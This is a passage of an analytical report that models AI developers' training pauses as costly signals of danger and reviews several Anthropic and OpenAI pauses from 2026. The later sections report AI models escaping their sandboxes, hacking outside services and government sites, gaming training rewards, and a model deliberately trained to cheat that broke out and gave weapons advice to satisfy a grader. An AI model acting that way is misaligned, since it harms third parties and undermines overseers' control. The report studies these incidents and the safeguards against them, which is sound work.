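Audited finances could show whether a developer was short of money or computing power, and whether it moved chips from research to paying customers during the pause. If an audit ruled out enough innocent reasons to lower the probability that a developer with a safe model would pause from 30% to 10%, an observer's belief that the model is unsafe, given a pause, would rise from 29% to 56%. Accounts are unlikely to show a failed training run, so an auditor would also need the training records.

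A stated trigger gives outsiders something specific to check, and OpenAI's pause in August 2026 had more than one. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test a model. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (roughly, "Slamming on the brakes: OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"), added that a forthcoming model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. A disappointing training run would not explain either trigger. But a trigger rules out other explanations only if someone outside the company can confirm it, and some readers asked what evidence they would be able to see.

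A developer could also give up the side benefits of pausing, as the blood donors did when they gave their payment to charity. For example, a developer suspected of wanting rules that hamper its rivals could support rules that would be hardest on itself. Bénabou and Tirole caution that turning down a reward doesn't always restore trust, because observers may suspect that the refusal is also for show.

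A pause is harder to explain away when firms in different circumstances do the same. A chip shortage might account for a pause at one company but not at a rival with plenty of chips. Suppose two developers are working on similar models that are either both dangerous or both safe, and each would independently pause with a probability of 50% if the models are dangerous and 30% if they are safe. An observer who initially puts the probability of danger at 20% should raise it to 29% after one pause and 41% after two. If innocent reasons for pausing are rare, so that each developer would pause with a probability of only 10% if the models are safe, two pauses should raise it to 86%.

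These figures hold only if the developers decide independently. If they use the same misleading test, both may be wrong for the same reason. If one pauses only because the other did, its pause adds little evidence. A coordinated pause of the kind Altman discussed might reduce the danger more than two separate pauses would, but an observer should count it as closer to one decision than two.

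## A model of an AI development pause as a signal of danger

In the examples so far, the probability of a pause was given, but it depends on what a developer would gain and lose by pausing. A small model illustrates this dependence. The model is original to this report, and all of its numbers are invented.

The developer privately knows whether the danger from its next model is high or low. Pausing costs *R* in forgone profit in either case, and it can bring three benefits:

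- *V* is the value to the developer of being believed. For example, governments might restrain its rivals, or customers might trust it more.
- *L* is the losses and legal liability that the developer itself avoids, such as a lawsuit after its model breaks into someone's computers.
- *rW* is the harm to everyone else that the pause prevents. *W* is the total wider harm, counted only as far as the developer cares about it, and *r* is the share of it that this developer's pause alone would prevent.

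Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The distinction between risks to investors and risks to everyone else is roughly the difference between *L* and *W*. A company that cared only about profit would have a *W* of zero. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a legal reason to expect a *W* above zero, since a public benefit corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, but this duty doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets.

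### The range of costs that separates the types

A developer that expects people to believe it pauses if:

*V* + *L* + *rW* ≥ *R*

For a pause to reveal the danger, a high-danger developer must be willing to pause and a low-danger developer must be unwilling, even though people would believe it too:

low-danger developer's *V* + *L* + *rW* < *R* ≤ high-danger developer's *V* + *L* + *rW*

| Developer's private knowledge | *V* | *L* | *W* | Total benefit if *r* = 0 | Total benefit if *r* = 0.2 |
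|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is high | 8 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Danger is low | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7.4 |

If the pause prevents none of the wider harm, the types separate when *R* is above 7 and at most 12. If it prevents a fifth of that harm, they separate when *R* is above 7.4 and at most 16. As with burned money, both types make the same sacrifice, but they separate because a high-danger developer gains more from pausing, which satisfies the single-crossing condition.

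If pausing requires a smaller sacrifice, some low-danger developers will imitate high-danger ones. Suppose that *r* is 0, that *R* is 5, and that 20 of every 100 developers know the danger is high. A low-danger developer would gain 7 from a pause that everyone believed, which is more than *R*, so some of them pause, and the public becomes less confident that a pause means danger. If *V* shrinks in proportion to that confidence, imitation stops being profitable when confidence falls to two thirds, because 6 × ⅔ + 1 = 5. At that point, all 20 high-danger developers and 10 of the 80 low-danger ones pause.

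| Cost of pausing, *R* | Who pauses if *r* = 0 | Belief in high danger after a pause | Who pauses if *r* = 0.2 | Belief in high danger after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Everyone | 20% | Everyone | 20% |
| 5 | All high-danger, 1 in 8 low-danger | 67% | All high-danger, 1 in 6 low-danger | 60% |
| 10 | High-danger only | 100% | High-danger only | 100% |
| 14 | Nobody | Bayes' rule gives no answer | High-danger only | 100% |
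| 20 | Nobody | Bayes' rule gives no answer | Nobody | Bayes' rule gives no answer |

Even a high-danger developer will keep working if pausing costs too much. Critics sometimes ask why a company that says it fears its own product doesn't just stop. This is a reasonable objection when the cost of pausing is 10, because only a low-danger developer would keep working. When the cost is 20, both types keep working, so an observer who started with a 20% probability of high danger should stay at 20%.

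The table assumes that the public would believe a costly pause. If people would dismiss any pause as a stunt, a high-danger developer with an *r* of 0 would get only its *L* of 4 by pausing, so at a cost of 10 it wouldn't pause. No developer would then pause, and the public would never find out that its cynicism was mistaken. The intuitive criterion rejects this outcome, because a low-danger developer would lose by pausing even if everyone took the pause as a sign of danger. But people in experiments often don't reason that way, and the public has seen few pauses to learn from.

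### Does it matter that rivals would carry on?

The usual objection to pausing alone is that someone else would build the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same argument to explain why the company no longer promises to meet its safety standards regardless of what others do. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

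This objection often conflates two claims. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which, according to Axios, acknowledges that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. That is a claim about *R*, the cost of pausing. The claim that a lone pause would achieve nothing is about *r*. The cost of a pause to a developer doesn't determine how much harm the pause prevents, so even a ruinously costly one could prevent a lot.

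Full replaceability means that *r* is 0. The wider harm then drops out of the decision, however much the developer cares about it, but *V* and *L* remain. In the example, the distance between the lowest and highest separating cost is:

(8 − 6) + (4 − 1) + *r* × (20 − 2) = 5 + 18*r*

| Share of the wider harm that the pause prevents, *r* | Costs that separate the types |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 9, at most 32 |
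| 0.2 | Above 7.4, at most 16 |
| 0 | Above 7, at most 12 |
| −0.2 | Above 6.6, at most 8 |
| −0.3 | None |

So a pause can reveal danger even if it does nothing directly to reduce it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes a stronger form of the objection, that a pause could hand the lead to careless rivals and leave the world less safe. In that case *r* is negative, and a developer that cares about the wider harm has a reason to keep going. Once a pause would make the wider harm about 28% worse, high-danger developers have less reason to pause than low-danger ones, and separation fails no matter how much the pause costs.

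The developer acts on its own estimate of *r*, which may be biased. Lawfare points out that each leading lab might think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue, though they can't all be right. The article cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, which asked every lab to pause training for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

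*V* can also depend on the wider harm. Suppose that a pause, if believed, would have a 10% chance of leading governments to stop every developer, preventing all of *W*. That chance is worth 2 to a high-danger developer and 0.2 to a low-danger one, which would explain almost all of the difference between their values of *V*. Replaceability doesn't remove this benefit, because it comes from persuading people and not from the work left undone. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would not create wider deliberation is therefore an objection to the assumed values of *V* as well as *r*, and needs separate evidence. If the claim is right and *V* is 6 for both types, the separating range at an *r* of 0 shrinks to costs above 7 and at most 10, and exists only because of *L*.

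If a developer is replaceable, *L* remains only for some kinds of danger. A developer that pauses avoids lawsuits over break-ins by its own model, whatever its rivals do. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." If a rival's model would cause extinction anyway, a pause would not save the developer, and there would be no lawsuits to avoid. A pause by a fully replaceable developer is therefore probably better evidence of dangers for which the developer could be held liable than of extinction.

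Competition also raises *R*, because customers can leave for a rival. Within limits, this makes a pause more convincing as a signal, though the same competition can make it less useful as a precaution. Suppose a developer with no close rivals would lose 5 by pausing, and one with strong rivals would lose 10. In the example, some low-danger developers would copy a pause if it lost them 5, but none would if it lost them 10, even with an *r* of 0.

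### When a low-danger developer gains more from being believed

The signaling model has assumed that *V* is larger when the danger is high, but the opposite could easily be true. A developer with a safe AI model can gain publicity for having built something frightening and still sell it a few months later. If its pause leads to strict new rules, its model will pass the required tests, and its rivals will share the burden of taking them. If a developer's model is truly dangerous, the rules that result from its pause might ban its best product.

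An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's June 2026 call for a pause mechanism as part of a broader effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. If so, how much Anthropic gains from being believed might depend little on how great the danger is.

Suppose *V* is 12 for a low-danger developer and still 8 for a high-danger one, and *r* is 0. Being believed would give a low-danger developer a total benefit of 13 and a high-danger one 12. A larger sacrifice can't solve this problem, because it deters high-danger developers before it deters their low-danger imitators. The same problem arises with Patell and Guest's aggressive government, which would outspend a restrained one to seem harmless.

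A pause can still carry some information in this case. At a cost of 8, enough low-danger developers also pause that the public is only 58% confident that a pause means high danger. At a cost of 10, the public is 75% confident. Above 10, high-danger developers would stop pausing before low-danger ones, so no pause could be convincing and nobody would pause. In the original example, public confidence could reach 100%.

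The types separate again if the other benefits differ enough to outweigh the difference in *V*. With an *r* of 0.2, the total benefits are 16 for high danger and 13.4 for low danger, so a pause costing 14 or 15 would separate the types. Replaceability therefore matters most when *V* is higher for low danger.

A promise to pause only if others do is much easier to imitate than a pause. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Santa Cruz Works' *AI Brake Check*, an opinion piece, describes the call for a pause on the eve of Anthropic's share offering as an expensive-looking signal of trustworthiness that "cost nothing", because it depends on global coordination. In the model, if a pause would cost 10 and the others have a 5% chance of stopping, the promise has an expected cost of only 0.5, so either type would make it.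 Anthropic's statement could still be sincere, and it would be tested if rivals did stop.

### What the developer gives up

*R* is lost profit, which can be much smaller than lost revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 16.8 billion dollars, 45% more than in the quarter before, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Suppose a pause had kept the next quarter's revenue flat when it would otherwise have grown by another 45%. The company would have lost about 7.6 billion dollars in sales. The lost profit would be about 0.8 billion if the pause also avoided a proportional rise in costs, but the full 7.6 billion if the company had already committed to those costs.

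Many of Anthropic's costs look hard to avoid, since Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly 800 billion dollars of computing power. But a training pause would free chips that can serve paying customers, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that a shortage of computing power can limit Anthropic's sales. A short pause might therefore raise profits at first, so *R* could be close to zero or negative.

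Losing market share costs more but takes time. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, and that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a three-month pause would erode 16 to 29% of a lead and a one-year pause 50 to 75%. Many business customers would stay for a while even if a rival had a better model, because they have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems.

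A fall in the company's valuation is often the most dramatic figure, but most of it reflects profits that investors no longer expect, so adding it to those lost profits would count the same loss twice. The valuation matters separately if the company needs to raise money or pay its staff in shares. Anthropic had 131 billion dollars on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could probably go without new investors for some time. But researchers who want to keep building models could leave for a rival. Their departure would raise *R* and lower *r*, since the rival would then move faster.

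These costs may be higher for a high-danger developer, because the most dangerous models are often the most capable and therefore the most profitable. This would reverse Spence's model, in which the honest sender has the lower cost. In the example with an *r* of 0, no pause can separate the types if the dangerous model's forgone profit exceeds the safe model's by 5 or more.

The public also has to know roughly what the pause costs. If a pause costs 10 but people believe it costs 5, they will wrongly suspect imitation. Outsiders have trouble judging computing contracts and profit margins, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

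### Training, products and the length of a pause

A company can pause by stopping the training of its next model or by refusing to sell one it has already built. Stopping training doesn't affect existing sales and may free chips, so most of its cost comes later, as rivals catch up. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales immediately, after paying to train it. But it can still use the model in its own research, which lowers *R*. Internal use also leaves some of the danger in place, so the company avoids less of *L*.

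A company can more easily provide evidence of danger once a model is finished, because outsiders can test it. A company that stops training is often warning about a model that doesn't exist yet. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether it has stopped, since Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. If a company can announce a pause and secretly keep training, the announcement costs it almost nothing, and both types will make it.

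A pause that someone else imposes, however expensive, reveals nothing about the developer's private knowledge, because both types of developer have to obey. It may reveal something about the government's private knowledge. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* discusses a government order of June 2026 that suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models, and notes that outsiders can hardly tell such an order from a pause that the company chose, because the models become unavailable either way. An order may be even more expensive than a voluntary pause. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now be wary of losing billions in revenue to a similar order, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries.

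The length of a pause determines whether its cost falls within the separating range. Suppose the first month costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on, because more customers leave as rivals improve. The total is then 6 after three months, 10 after four and 15 after five. With an *r* of 0, only a four-month pause separates the types, because a low-danger developer would imitate a three-month pause and a high-danger developer would not accept a five-month one. With an *r* of 0.2, either four or five months would separate them. The three-month halt that some people have proposed could be too short or too long in practice, depending on how quickly costs rise.

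This calculation favors short pauses, because it assumes that *L* and *W* don't depend on how long the pause lasts. A developer that resumes with the problem unsolved has only delayed the harm. A brief pause prevents much of it only if the developer uses the time to find a fix or persuades others to act.

On the day it is announced, an open-ended pause may be weaker evidence of danger than a fixed one, even though it sounds more serious. A low-danger developer can plan to resume after three months, at a total cost of 6, while a high-danger developer may expect to need five months, at a total cost of 15. With an *r* of 0, the low-danger developer would be willing to announce an open-ended pause and the high-danger developer would not. The evidence gets stronger if the pause lasts, provided that governments and customers wait before responding. If they gave the developer what it wanted on the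 first day, it could resume the next week having given up almost nothing. Weiss raised the same objection about students who enroll and then leave.

A fixed length or a published condition for resuming would make this harder. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who decides. The company's plans suggest that it would find a very long pause hard to accept. Mowshowitz reports that in its S-1, Anthropic describes a business that depends on using AI to build better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A pause that threatened that plan could easily cost more than even an alarmed developer would accept.

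### The debate about a fictional Anthropic pause

*Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (Ruby, 2026) is a fictional story published on April 1, 2026, on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In it, Anthropic stops training new models and sets no date for resuming, but keeps its existing services running. Analysts in the story estimate that the company has lost $150 to $250 billion in value. Lawmakers who had laughed at a moratorium start to support it, and five countries call for emergency negotiations.

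In the story, the case for costly signaling is that people could dismiss a company's safety research as public relations but would find it much harder to dismiss a loss of two hundred billion dollars. A skeptic disagrees and predicts that the company will lobby for slow and burdensome rules that lock in its lead. The skeptic is describing a low-danger developer with a large *V*. The skeptic is right only if the company expects the rules to be worth more than the pause costs, which seems unlikely if the pause costs two hundred billion dollars but quite possible if it costs two billion.

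But ruling out the cynical explanation doesn't establish the alarming one. In the model, neither type of developer makes a sacrifice that is too large, so an observer who saw one would have to conclude that something in the model was wrong. The developer might care about the wider harm far more than anyone had assumed, or it might be mistaken or irrational. One reader of the story wrote that if such a pause happened today without evidence, Anthropic would seem irrational.

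Another commenter said that only evidence other people could examine would persuade them. In the story, Anthropic says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate" for models at this level, and journalists have to rely on anonymous leaks. The commenter thought that if journalists had to ask why the company had paused, the pause had already failed. They compared the case to that of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 for not being consistently candid but never produced evidence that convinced powerful people, and Altman returned within days. The commenter argued that a company that really was frightened would have found something specific that would frighten other experts too.

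Ruby accepted that a real pause would need a better explanation than the story gives, and that so many governments probably wouldn't react so quickly. The story was meant to challenge the idea that a unilateral pause would do nothing. Ruby put the chance of adequate laws below 50%, even after a serious international effort to legislate. The claim that a pause would have some effect is more modest than the story's title suggests, and easier to defend. A pause could change *V* by attracting attention, even if the attention wasn't enough to stop other developers.

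One commenter proposed a different pause that would combine the sacrifice with outside verification. The company would first try every cheaper fix while the delay cost it perhaps 2 billion dollars a day in valuation. If nothing worked, it would ask METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to review its evidence. It would then show the other labs that no known technique could fix the problem, and take a draft policy to Congress and the United Nations. The commenter didn't mention that trying cheaper fixes first would also make the pause better evidence of a serious problem, because a developer with a minor problem would probably solve it before pausing.

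The model shows how much a reviewer could help. Suppose governments and customers adopt a rule of responding to a pause only if a reviewer confirms the danger. The reviewer does so 90% of the time when the danger is high and 10% of the time when it is low. With an *r* of 0, the expected benefits of pausing become:

high danger: 0.9 × 8 + 4 = 11.2

low danger: 0.1 × 6 + 1 = 1.6

Any cost above 1.6 and at most 11.2 now separates the types. One in eight low-danger developers would have copied a pause costing 5 before, but now none would. In the example with rising monthly costs, two months would be enough instead of four. The reviewer also solves the problem of a low-danger developer that gains more from being believed, because even with a *V* of 12, its expected benefit from pausing is only 2.2.

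These gains depend on a competent reviewer that the company can't influence, and on someone checking that training has stopped. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed the danger in 60% of low-danger cases, a low-danger developer with a *V* of 12 would expect a benefit of 8.2, and low-danger developers would again imitate most cheap pauses.

Another reader suggested a way for labs to find out whether a joint pause was possible before any of them gave up revenue. Each chief executive could privately press a button if they were worried enough to discuss a pause, and the system would connect those who had pressed it only if there were at least two. A worried executive would then not have to say so publicly and risk being ignored by rivals. But pressing the button is cheap talk, and an executive who didn't intend to pause might press it to learn which rivals were worried. The labs would therefore still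 need a way to verify one another's evidence and to check that everyone had stopped.

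## How governments and the public read the AI pauses of 2026

The pause in Ruby's story costs Anthropic at least 150 billion dollars in value. The real pauses of 2026 cost much less. In three of the four cases below, the companies halted only training and testing and kept selling the models they had already released.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
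| Anthropic, from April 7 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | Access to a new model, except for selected partners |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Nothing they already had, though a new model came later |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Nothing they already had |
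| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Nothing they already had |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-known earlier case of a company withholding a model, OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text, and OpenAI feared people would misuse the full model. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. A reviewer in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* found GPT-2 "Impressive, not terrifying." No disaster followed, so people who remembered the episode had some reason to discount the next such warning.

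On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, under a program called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that the partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic backed the program with 100 million dollars in usage credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that some of Amazon's cloud customers could also get the model, so Anthropic was withholding it from the general public but not from the whole market.

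Estimates of the cost vary widely. The podcaster Rob Wiblin called the decision "quite a costly one" and thought the model would probably have pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue from $30 billion into the hundreds of billions. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Wiblin gave no basis for this figure and that Anthropic might be building excitement for a model that wasn't ready, ahead of its share offering.

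Later results suggest that Wiblin's figure was much too high. 刘 reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed 65 billion dollars by the end of July, after the company released a public version of the model. Even if this version had immediately caused the whole rise from 30 billion, releasing it two months earlier would have brought in about 6 billion dollars more. The true figure is probably far lower, because Anthropic's revenue was already growing fast and customers who couldn't buy Mythos could buy its other models.

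The evidence that came with the announcement was detailed but open to dispute. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the test left out some of Firefox's main defenses, and that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. Without those two, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

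One reader of the post replied that companies don't usually advertise a business product by calling it extremely dangerous. This argument is weak here, because skill at hacking also implies skill at programming. The reader's better argument was that Anthropic had also admitted mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered, such as accidentally training a model on its own written reasoning, and it is hard to see how these admissions would attract customers.

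Independent observers disagreed too. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026). The columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted work on the war with Iran to warn readers of The New York Times about the model. In response, Newport questioned the alarm in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* Axios reported that the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

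When Anthropic released a public version about two months later, the AI critic Gary Marcus summed up the strategy as "Scare, hype, release." In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (Marcus), he noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement, and that three of the people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement were now at Anthropic. But a release after two months also fits Anthropic's stated aim of giving the industry time to prepare. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards meant to block the hacking abilities that had caused the alarm.

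Two reports that summer made it harder to argue that Anthropic had invented those abilities. On July 30, the company reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, a later version, had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards, so these incidents don't show that a public release in April would have been a disaster.

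### The suspension that Anthropic didn't choose

On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) confirms the order, and *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the frustration of businesses that had been using the two models.

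This was the only 2026 halt discussed here that took away products customers already had, and the only one in which the developer argued that the danger was small. Officials had told Anthropic they were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and would get similar results from rival models that the government had left alone. The lost sales are therefore no evidence that Anthropic was worried.

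The order isn't clear evidence of what the government believed either. Some observers saw it as punishment, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," wrote Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher. If developers now expect alarming statements to provoke orders like this, fewer will make such statements for publicity, and the remaining statements will be better evidence of danger. But some developers with real concerns may also keep quiet.

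### OpenAI's two-week training pause

OpenAI's first pause came after models it was testing escaped their sandbox in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them one at a time. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

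OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and product work continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

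OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure for lost sales. The only number it published was an estimate that monitoring would use extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the work a model does when it produces output. If a third of a company's computing went into monitored inference, the monitoring would add less than 7% to the total. Unlike the pause, this extra computing would continue for as long as the monitoring does.

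Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the break-in. 刘 reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, so even the higher estimate equals less than three hours of losses. The investigation was only part of the expense, but nothing OpenAI published suggests a sacrifice as large as the fictional one.

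The delay to Astra could have cost more. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (roughly, "OpenAI continues to pause frontier training"; 杨, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that later releases would slip, and that executives declined to estimate by how much. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was already planning Astra's general release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the new safeguards would impose a different kind of cost by sometimes interrupting customers' legitimate work.

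Some informed observers thought the pause was sincere. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called it a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, saw it as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing badly behaved models. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Freedman added that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. If Freedman is right, the pause helped OpenAI keep its staff and was therefore less of a sacrifice.

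The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also drew conclusions from what OpenAI had done. Its public record of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry on the August 7 announcement, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), which classes Astra as a hazard and cites OpenAI's internal assessment and precautions as evidence that the danger was credible. This is close to the inference in the signaling models, although the OECD relied on the company's words as well as its actions.

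Others were dismissive. The Chinese news agency Cailianshe opened its report, *OpenAI又宣布"暂缓前沿模型训练"？* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI is suspending frontier training again?"), by calling the announcement the latest fashion in showing off a model's power. Some online commenters linked the pause to the staff departures and wondered whether AI labs would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. 刘 agrees that outsiders can hardly distinguish a pause made for safety from one made because training went badly.

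Later tests make a failed run an unlikely explanation for the delay to Astra. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) that the model scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about. It also found a way to take over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. OpenAI ran or commissioned these tests, but it would be strange to present a failed model as the first to reach the company's highest danger level. The results are weaker evidence about the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra.

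The suspicion about weak finances is harder to assess. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. A safety pause might have given the company a flattering explanation for falling behind. But a company that is losing ground also has more to lose by delaying its next model, so OpenAI's finances could make the pause either more or less credible.

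Altman replied that making AI safe mattered more than any company's momentum. He said the decision came from a series of research findings rather than one decisive event, and that nobody should take it as a sign of imminent catastrophe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company already had tools that could have detected what the models intended, but had not used them in the test that led to the break-in because it had underestimated the models.

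The break-in was much easier to verify than these motives, because Hugging Face knew somebody had hacked it. Outsiders could not check Astra's abilities in the same way, and OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in when it announced the pause.

### Anthropic's pause, disclosed afterwards

On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some work after the July incidents. It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It had also stopped, for several weeks, using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a model. Most of this training had resumed by the time the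 public learned of the pause, though some environments remained on hold.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts the two statements. The first was about the models' growing abilities and the second was about flawed test environments, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. But the pause had probably begun before August 14, so anyone who took the earlier statement to mean that training was continuing as normal would have been wrong.

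Anthropic did not estimate what the pause cost. It may have given up more in the spring, before the incidents. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features for a time. None of this seems to have held back sales for long. According to figures Mowshowitz gives, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, when the training pause took place.

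The disclosure included unusually specific evidence. Anthropic had deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the simulated cyberattacks. The experiment gives a reason for pausing that other developers could test on their own models.

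The timing of Anthropic's disclosure leaves its motive uncertain. Anthropic did not announce its pause when it began, which counts against publicity as the motive, but it disclosed the pause only after OpenAI had received credit for one of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety, without slowing so much that they lose customers, while both prepare to sell shares. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* welcomes the pause as a start but suggests that such statements let companies pose as champions of safety without taking much initiative.

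Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes of pace were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns rather than "ad hoc decisions." His point applies to all three training pauses, since outsiders learned of each one from the company after it had begun. If outsiders can't detect a halt in training until the developer announces it, the halt is unlikely to have had much effect on customers and rivals.

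### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI announced another pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, and others that reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. The agents do not seem to have obtained anything secret. Transluce, which evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

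In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had paused from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Readers could easily have concluded instead that the government incidents caused the pause. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. As in August, it gave no estimate of lost revenue.

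The September pause is further evidence that OpenAI's safety problem was real, and it suggests that the August fixes were not enough. But experts interviewed by the Russian radio station Business FM doubted that OpenAI would really give up time to its rivals and thought public relations might have played a part, according to *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI announced a pause in the AI race, but experts didn't believe it"). Their doubt about lost time was reasonable given the pause's length. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again, and breaks of a week or two may become an ordinary part of developing powerful models, much as airlines ground planes for repairs. Such breaks could still make models safer, but they would no longer be much of a sacrifice.

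### The response in Washington

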